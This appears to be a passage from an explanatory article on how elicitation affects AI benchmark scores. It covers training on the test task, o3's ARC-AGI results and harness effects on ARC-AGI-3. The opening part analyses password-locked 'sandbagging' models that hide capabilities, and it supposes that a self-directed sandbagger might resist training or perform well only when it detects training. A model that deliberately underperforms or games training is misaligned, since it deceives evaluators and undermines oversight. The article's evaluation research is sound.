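Some of the benign models also improved, although they had no lock to remove. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging on that test. The reference model gained 10 points on the reasoning problems in one part of BIG-Bench Hard. It gained just as much there after training on a transcript from a programming test, which can't have taught it those specific puzzles. The training more likely caused a general change, such as a better answer format or more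 careful working.

These gains are false positives for sandbagging, but they don't necessarily mean that the models learned a new capability. The red team knew that Baobab wasn't hiding anything on purpose, but not that it was already showing everything it could. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original models may have been under-elicited.

Training a model for one purpose can easily change how it performs on other tasks, as happened with Baobab. The red team wanted only to give it odd habits, but trained it on correct answers to problems from several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard. Before the blue team started work on the model, its score had risen from 42% to 55% on GPQA Diamond and from 82% to 92% on BIG-Bench Hard. The gains may come partly from ordinary improvement and partly from memorizing the questions.

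### Winning the same game again

Tic-tac-toe was the clearest case in which scores rose without the skill they seem to measure. The models had to win or draw against a program that played perfectly. Before training, several did poorly, with Maple succeeding in 5% of its games and Baobab in 28%. After training on one demonstration, most models scored close to 100%.

The program always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could get the same result every time by repeating the moves from its demonstration, without understanding the game. Even if the model moves first and the game fills the board, it has only 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible sequences of moves against such an opponent. Remembering one takes less than 10 bits, so little that the information account would normally suggest elicitation. Testing the model against an opponent that varied its moves would show whether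 it had learned to play.

When the blue team trained Cedar on a science question from GPQA Diamond, its tic-tac-toe score rose by 41 points, to as much as 100%. The science transcript contained no moves to copy, so Cedar must already have been able to play. But training Cedar on tic-tac-toe produced no significant improvement on any other test, as one would expect if Cedar had mostly learned a sequence of moves.

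Testing on a task other than the one demonstrated is therefore informative, but it can miss a sandbagger that hides only one skill. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its score on such problems by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. Its lock depended on how the prompt laid out the list of tools, and reasoning problems have no such list. Training models not to refuse requests also failed. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the sandbaggers' test scores generally went down.

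### Choosing the best epoch

Part of the overshoot comes from how the blue team chose its result. The team trained the model on a single transcript, measured it after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), and kept the version with the largest uplift on the test itself. This selection would have produced an apparent gain even if training had done nothing.

If a model's true score stays at 50%, each measurement on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 points, so scores of 45% or 55% are unsurprising. An evaluator who takes ten independent measurements and keeps the highest can expect it to be too high by about 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points. Measurements from the same training run on the same questions aren't independent, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation is still about 5.4 points.

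The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows that selection alone could account for a good part of a 10-point gain in a benign model. Selection can't account for Cedar's or Oak's much larger gains, but it does affect the finding that Cedar always exceeded its password score, because the researchers compared the best of several measurements after training with a password score that wasn't selected this way.

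A second problem, besides luck, is that two epochs may produce models with really different strengths, and choosing between them by their test scores uses the test answers to shape the model. METR's separation of development and test tasks remedies both problems. Niyigaba and colleagues did something like this by tuning every method on 400 questions set aside for that purpose. Doing the same would have left the blue team fewer questions for each measurement, a real drawback on a test with 78 challenges.

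### Whether to train anyway

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, even though this training didn't let them reliably tell sandbaggers from benign models, because removal is an easier goal than detection. An auditor trying to detect sandbagging must avoid both missed cases and false accusations, while an evaluator who only wants to be sure that no model is underperforming can train all of them without knowing which were sandbagging.

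This is good advice for an evaluator who mainly fears missing a danger, and a single demonstration is a small intervention compared with the 2,000 examples in the programming assistant case. But it rests on the assumption that overestimation is harmless, which is true only for some targets. Oak's 63% fairly describes what outsiders with the weights could get. For a closed product, an evaluator who used the same training could credit a benign model with 10 points that no customer will see, or with mastery of tic-tac-toe.

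The method also needs a correct demonstration, and people may be unable to write one for an open-ended task such as original research. Demonstrations from another model can disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems. Reinforcement learning avoids both difficulties when people can judge the results, but a model might defeat it by consistently underperforming.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a model that sandbags of its own accord. Password-locked models are trained to follow a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their hidden skills may be unusually easy to elicit. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might resist training, or perform well only when it recognized that it was in training. But it might also have to reason about its strategy in writing, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar.

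The evidence on overshoot is also limited by its small sample. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models across both games, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model. That is enough to establish that an uplift can exceed the hidden capability and that benign models can show an uplift too, but not how large an uplift must be before sandbagging becomes the likelier explanation.

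## Training on the kind of task the benchmark uses

Developers often train a model on problems like those in a benchmark long before an evaluator sees the model. If one developer does this more than another, a comparison of their models partly measures how much each was trained on such problems. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. For example, a developer might mix question-and-answer exercises into pre-training, or try several data mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark scores.

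Researchers agree that contamination, or training on the benchmark's actual questions, breaks the rules. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task, meaning the kind of task the benchmark uses, as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

In the programming assistant case, the evaluator would be training on the test task if the 2,000 examples were new programs, each with one flaw and a line number as the answer. The copy would then also score about 60 on other programs of the same kind. It might do worse on what customers bring to the product, such as a large code base with an unknown number of flaws. Training on the test task can elicit a capability, teach one, or do both.

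Contamination checks don't detect training on the kind of task a benchmark uses. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A model whose training data passed this check could still have practised hundreds of command-line tasks before taking a command-line test.

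Even contamination can be hard to detect. According to the review of earlier research in *BAITBENCH* (2026), paraphrased test questions get past software that looks for matching text, and a dataset derived from a benchmark can indirectly bring the benchmark's content into training. Information can also leak when someone repeatedly scores a model on the same held-out questions, as the blue team did to choose the best epoch.

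### How the newer models lost their lead

From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen put instruction data into pre-training, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training data to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before November 2023 and those from after it. They tested them all on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation to the scores:

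A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy and C is pre-training compute, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). Accuracy stays at the chance level r until log C reaches c, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. θ, the number of interest, is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. If the equation predicts 45% for an older model and θ is 7 points, it predicts 52% for a newer model trained with the same compute.

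The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

They also tried to recreate the lead using only older models. They fine-tuned one group on the task data and left the other unchanged, which produced a slightly larger lead than the original. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed it again. The table gives each lead in percentage points.

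| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models over untouched older ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Memorized test questions could also explain why newer models did better, so the researchers varied the format. MMLU normally lists four lettered options, and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the option the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. The newer models' lead was about 7 points with lettered options and less than 1 point in the cloze format.

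The same pattern appeared on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the usual cloze format, newer and older models differed by only about a point or less. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Models that had memorized the questions should have done better in both formats. The newer models apparently knew little more than the older ones but were better at multiple-choice tests.

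The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because there is no comparable change of format, and 600,000 problems are enough to teach a model a good deal of school mathematics. The newer models may really have been better at it until fine-tuning taught the older ones the same skill. Fine-tuning removed the lead with very little compute compared with pre-training, but the equal scores afterwards don't rule out an earlier difference in capability.

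The correction also reduces the apparent rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy that models had reached at each level of compute, and equal fine-tuning shrank the improvement since November 2023 to about a sixth. This measure doesn't capture that newer models can be much smaller for the same compute and performance. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, for instance, and a smaller model is cheaper to run and fine-tune.

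### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the correction much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning on each benchmark's training data. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each pairing of model and benchmark, 1,464 in total.

Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks' rankings of models agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

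Fine-tuning might have produced this agreement by making the models alike in some way that has little to do with their earlier abilities. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in pre-training. The models' ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuned rankings therefore seem to reflect something the base models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

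The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

Equal preparation might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats competition for benchmark rankings as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always gain by changing strategy alone. If every model receives the same tuning before the test, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality.

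Choosing the training data is a practical difficulty. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. Two evaluators who chose different datasets could therefore report very different scores, even if both gave every model equal preparation.

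Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved problem. The model first practises on that problem with reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. Because the model trains on the test questions, though without the answer key, the researchers checked for overfitting. They trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

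Before this preparation, models fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished. Llama 3.2 3B's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and the lead of a model fine-tuned from it fell from 49 points to 6. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add something new.

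The size of the change is uncertain because the "before" scores came from earlier papers, which may have used different prompts and settings. But the "after" scores are good evidence that the base models already had most of the ability, because one solved problem and the model's own majority answers can supply far less mathematics than 600,000 training problems.

Majority voting doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs may look different. It can also fail badly when the model hasn't learned what the task requires. In a test on hospital cases, a Qwen model that wasn't given the practice problem ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

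### Capabilities that fine-tuning brings forward

On some tasks, models perform at chance level up to a certain scale and then improve quickly, which researchers call emergence. Fine-tuning changes the scale at which this happens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned their older models on multiple-choice questions and estimated how much pre-training compute a model needed before it began to beat chance on MMLU.

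| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores start to rise (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

With 64,000 examples, a model needed about 23 times less compute. Some researchers attribute emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer gets no credit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the jump on MMLU remained with a score based on the probabilities that models assigned to the answers.

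Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this effect to forecast what larger models would do without fine-tuning. They measured a model's scale by its pre-training loss, L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Their equation for performance is

performance = a × max(E(D) − L, 0) + b

A model performs at chance until its loss falls below a threshold. Fine-tuning on more examples raises that threshold, so weaker models, which have higher losses, can do better than chance. For example, if the threshold were 1.8 with prompting alone and 2.0 after fine-tuning, a model with a loss of 1.9 would perform at chance when prompted but better than chance when fine-tuned.

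The researchers fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of pre-training, on datasets of different sizes. The threshold followed the curve E(D) = k × (log D)^β + m, with k, β and m fitted to the data. To predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

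Snell and colleagues' predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks they tried. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models that had used only about a quarter of the compute needed for the capability to emerge. On the other two, it needed models that had used about half. That gives little warning of a dangerous capability, and Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted performance over a thousandfold increase in compute for tasks on which models were already improving. They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the capability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, but had no model of that size to test the prediction.

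MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on its test questions and scored the models on its validation questions. This avoided contamination because the two sets of questions are different, but the models had still trained on exactly the kind of task they were scored on.

The forecasts work whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent capability or speeds up a change that would otherwise need more pre-training. An evaluator who fine-tunes a small model until it succeeds has therefore learned something about larger models, but hasn't shown that the small model could do the task before fine-tuning.

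### What a model could become

One objection to equal fine-tuning is that it measures what a model could do after more training rather than what the deployed model can do. If a rival company's assistant finds 40 of the 100 flaws as released, and both products reach 60 after the same fine-tuning, the evaluator might call the models equal, but a customer who can't fine-tune either should still buy the rival's.

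Zhang and colleagues accept the distinction. They say their method measures a model's potential and should complement direct testing, not replace it. They argue that potential matters most to someone choosing a model to adapt, since the best model before adaptation may not be the best afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly reply that people rarely use base models "as is", so comparing their unadapted scores makes little sense.

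This is a convincing reply for base models and for companies that plan to fine-tune what they buy. It doesn't help with a finished product whose users can only write prompts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. That is a fair way to hold a race, but the results don't show how fast a runner would be without that training.

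Equal fine-tuning is also designed to compare models, whereas a safety threshold concerns an absolute level of capability. Two models may score the same after training on a dangerous task even if neither could do it before.

### The two versions of o3

ARC-AGI-1, which is unrelated to ARC Challenge, is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that OpenAI's o3, later known as o3-preview, scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept private. The model made six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, using about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

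OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, but getting all seven right would have raised the score only to 60%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the drop from 76% to 53% is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

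At high effort, the released model returned only 37 answers, of which 82%, or about 30, were correct. Its score on all 100 puzzles could in principle have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize excluded the result because the puzzles the model answered tended to be the easier ones. These tests therefore don't show how much of the drop would have remained at the highest setting.

ARC Prize listed five differences between the two versions, each of which could have affected the score.

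| Difference | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The released o3 is a different model | It may be less capable in general |
| It accepts images, while the preview handled only text | Training on images may help or hurt on puzzles of this kind |
| It can't use as much compute per task as the preview did | Less reasoning or fewer attempts may lower the score |
| OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, but didn't train the released model on ARC-AGI directly | The preview had more practice with the task |
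| OpenAI fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products | This may have weakened its puzzle solving |

The o3 preview was trained on the test task, so its score and GPT-4o's 5% came from models with different preparation. No one has shown that this training involved contamination. ARC Prize publishes the training set for developers to use, and it kept the 100 scored puzzles separate. The released o3 probably had some practice too, because the public puzzles are widely available online.

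OpenAI staff said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that the company did not further fine-tune the final version for this kind of task. This makes it less likely that OpenAI built a special model for the test, but it doesn't show that the puzzles had little effect, since 75% of the public set is still 300 puzzles. In the sandbagging experiments, a single transcript raised some benign models' scores by 10 points.

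Compute clearly mattered too. Going from six samples to 1,024 added about 12 points to the preview's score, and going from low to medium effort added 12 points to the released model's. Neither comparison shows how much compute contributed to the difference between the two versions, because ARC Prize never ran them with the same amount. Since all five things changed at once, most of the drop could come from the missing practice, the reduced compute, or a weaker underlying model.

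To isolate the effect of training on the puzzles, OpenAI would have had to train a second copy of the preview without them but otherwise in the same way, and ARC Prize would have had to test both copies on the same 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledged in December 2024 that it had not tested a version that wasn't trained on the puzzles. If such a copy had scored 70% with six samples, training on the puzzles would account for about 6 points of the preview's score, or about 31 points if the copy had scored 45%.

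The test would need to cover both compute levels, because the effect of practice may depend on the amount of compute. Suppose the copy without practice scored 45% with six samples and 80% with 1,024. Practice would then add about 31 points at the lower level but about 8 at the higher one. Fine-tuning the released o3 on the same 300 puzzles would be easier for OpenAI, but it would measure what practice adds to the released model, which may differ from what it added to the preview.

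## When the scaffold supplies the capability

Training on similar puzzles may have raised the o3 preview's score. An evaluator can also raise a score without training, by changing the scaffold. Whether the new score still applies to the deployed system depends on what the scaffold contributed.

### What a scaffold can contribute

A scaffold can restore conditions that the deployed system already has. Suppose a deployed programming assistant sees a customer's whole program, but the evaluator's test software cuts each program off after 30 lines. If the evaluator removes the cutoff, the score rises and reflects the product's performance more accurately.

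She might instead add tools or memory that the product lacks. For example, she could let the model run each program on inputs it chooses and watch for crashes. The higher score is real, but it measures what the model and the tool can do together.

In other cases, the scaffold encodes part of the solution. If the evaluator knows that her test covers a dozen kinds of flaw, she could write a script that marks every line matching one of them, so that the model only has to choose among the marked lines. Much of the skill being measured would then be hers, and a good enough script could do well without a model.

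Whether a scaffold feature restores the model's normal working conditions or adds a capability depends on the product. Memory of earlier steps, for example, is an addition only if the assistant doesn't normally keep it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and responds with one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 games and withheld 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of those, the Semi-Private set, and reserves the other 55 for its own competition.

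The score rewards players for solving a level in few actions. If a typical successful human tester needed h actions and the model needed a, then

level score = the smaller of (h/a)² and 1.15.

If a person took 10 actions to finish a level, a model that takes 20 earns 25% for it, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall score is the average across games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without penalty.

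ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. By ARC Prize's description, and OpenAI's account of the version it examined in July 2026, it works roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, along with the record of the game so far.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
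3. The harness carries out the action and saves the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. The cycle repeats. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the history gets too long, the harness condenses it through compaction instead of cutting off the beginning.

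### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on the Semi-Private games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The table gives scores in percent and costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Adapter's lead in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
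|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in the adapter, and the run cost about $7,300 less. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two between the adapter scores mean little.

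The table doesn't show which memory feature made the difference. With effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points, so better handling of the visible record may matter a great deal. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its reply, which the harness saves.

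The adapter contains no hints about the games, and ARC Prize doesn't give models tools such as code execution by default. OpenAI uses the same two memory features in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. The adapter therefore mostly restores normal conditions, and 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do on such games within OpenAI's products. The Standard score is still useful for judging how well the model manages with only the notes it chooses to keep. It may also be closer to what customers get from software they build on Astra without these features.

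### Why 99.9% against 7.8% mixes two tests

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the two scores differed in both model and harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

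In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a difference of about 55 points. The remaining 37 points of the headline difference come from moving Astra to the adapter. A fair comparison within the adapter would need Sol's score there on the same private games. If Sol had scored 30%, for instance, Astra would be ahead by about 70 points rather than 55. The gap between two models can therefore depend on which harness they share.

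### The argument over a minimal harness

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness in July 2026, before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. Under the Standard harness, Sol lost its earlier reasoning and had to work out the game again before every action. It also lost its oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings in its products, because a minimal harness understates what those products can do.

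ARC Prize had a good reason for wanting a common harness, because people can put so much of their own understanding into a harness that the score is no longer a good measure of the model. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that directly encodes the solutions, scoring 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. ARC Prize also wanted to compare developers' models under the same conditions, and it argues that a future general intelligence shouldn't need help designed for each new task.

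François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings make developers harder to compare, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's current testing policy allows both harnesses and requires separate, labeled results.

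OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, and it tested Sol on public games that the model might have seen in training. But Sol was the same model in both conditions, so familiarity alone can't easily explain a threefold difference. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra on private games also found a large gap in the same direction. OpenAI's argument is therefore convincing for its own products. It doesn't justify every scaffold that raises a score, because few scaffolds are both part of the product and as free of task-specific help as OpenAI's.

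A common harness also isn't equally fair to every model. If a developer trains a model to rely on its earlier reasoning, discarding that reasoning hurts its performance more than it hurts that of a model that writes everything in its notes. An evaluator who dismissed all scaffold gains as inflation would have underestimated Astra by 37 points.

The gap may be smaller for some newer models. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives 81.17% as the best published Standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 97.72% in November 2026. The higher score presumably comes from the adapter, so the gap would be about 17 points.

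### The Strands claim of 99.95%

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, produced a much larger gain, according to its developers. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the toolkit and compares it with the model's official 30.16%, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The two figures almost certainly come from different games. The developers mention 25 games, the size of the public set, while ARC Prize's official scores use the 55 Semi-Private games. The 70-point difference therefore combines a change of scaffold with a change of test. The developers also reported the higher score themselves.

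Nobody can correct for this by assuming that the public games are easier, because ARC Prize's descriptions of them conflict. Its April 2026 paper describes them as easier, but its current policy describes them as harder than the Semi-Private set. Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones fit the paper's description, but they come from only one model.

The Strands scaffold also adds a lot by saving every board to a file and letting the model search that history, write programs and run them. The developers call it the harness that customers use in production every day. That is true of the general toolkit, but the code that displays and records the board and queues the model's moves is specific to these games.

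Its design follows PRO-LONG, a scaffold from Duke University. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what the saved history contributes by comparing two coding agents, only one of which had a complete log of the game. The log added 15.7 to 21.0 points on the public games for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The gains were clearest in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules, as one would expect if memory caused them.

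Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with the log, so the agent must have scored at least 21% without it. ARC Prize's official figure for the same model was 0.5%. Coding tools may account for much of that difference, although the games and the limits on actions also differed. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, it described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

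Three questions help to interpret a score like the one from Strands.

### Do users have this scaffold?

An evaluator can answer this most directly by testing the scaffold that customers use. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Skeptics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their programming agents, Claude Code and Codex.

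METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two scaffolds with METR's own, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. To estimate uncertainty, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat METR's other scaffold, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

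A product's scaffold can work less well in a test than it does for customers. METR notes that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, while its tasks require the model to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was present to reply. METR also had to correct some scores because its software had rejected right answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. The result fits METR's 2024 finding that large gains are hard to achieve once a model is well trained as an agent. However, the result covers only two models, and the model OpenAI tuned for Codex might have done better in that scaffold.

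Users also need to be able to afford the scaffold. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, from 31% to 54%. Poetiq published the code, so anyone can run it, but the harness also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A company with a valuable problem might pay 38 times as much, but a casual customer probably wouldn't.

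The computing budget can also change the measured capability, even when the scaffold's design stays the same. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI tested models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models benefited more. A test with a low budget can therefore underestimate what a model would do for a user with a larger one.

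### Does it work on unseen tasks?

ARC Prize checked this before it released ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran them on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. Performance was extremely uneven. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

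*ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The example supports a weaker claim, because neither game was among the three that the researchers were given. It shows that help which greatly improves results in one game can be useless in another, but not that the difference depended on whether the builders had seen the game.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write 27 harnesses and revise each one twice after seeing its results on five games. Another 20 public games played no part in the revisions. The harnesses initially averaged 26.1 out of 100 on the five games and 24.5 on the other 20. After the revisions, average scores rose by 8.4 points on the five games but by only 2.8 on the other 20. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.4 to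 7.4, so the harnesses may not have improved on those 20 games.

About two thirds of the average gain therefore failed to carry over. An evaluator who saw only the five development games would have overestimated the revisions' average benefit on other games about threefold. Some harnesses still scored close to 100, so a harness can work well on games its builder didn't study. Models made these revisions, and people might do better or worse.

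Tuning on public tasks doesn't always lead to such a drop. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a scaffold that its developer tuned on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The scaffold scored 76.1% on those puzzles and 72.9% on unseen Semi-Private puzzles.

Many of the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games have no comparable check to support them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that a harness called Kepler, which was developed on the 25 public games, reached 100% on all of them with Opus 5. Kepler's author also disclosed a perfect run that was invalid because source code had leaked. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports near-perfect results, but concludes only that the public set has become too easy to distinguish the best systems.

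### Does a weaker model gain as much?

If a scaffold encodes the solution, the choice of model matters little. For example, ARC Prize's replay of human moves would give any model a score of 100%. When a scaffold helps a weak model nearly as much as a strong one and the two end up with similar scores, the scaffold probably supplies most of the capability being measured.

A lower score with a scaffold is harder to interpret than a higher one, because the model may be too weak to use the scaffold. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 in a more elaborate harness. After training with guidance from a stronger model, it solved 47 to 52, partly because it had learned to operate the harness.

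Evaluators also can't assume that stronger models need less help from the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The difference was only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

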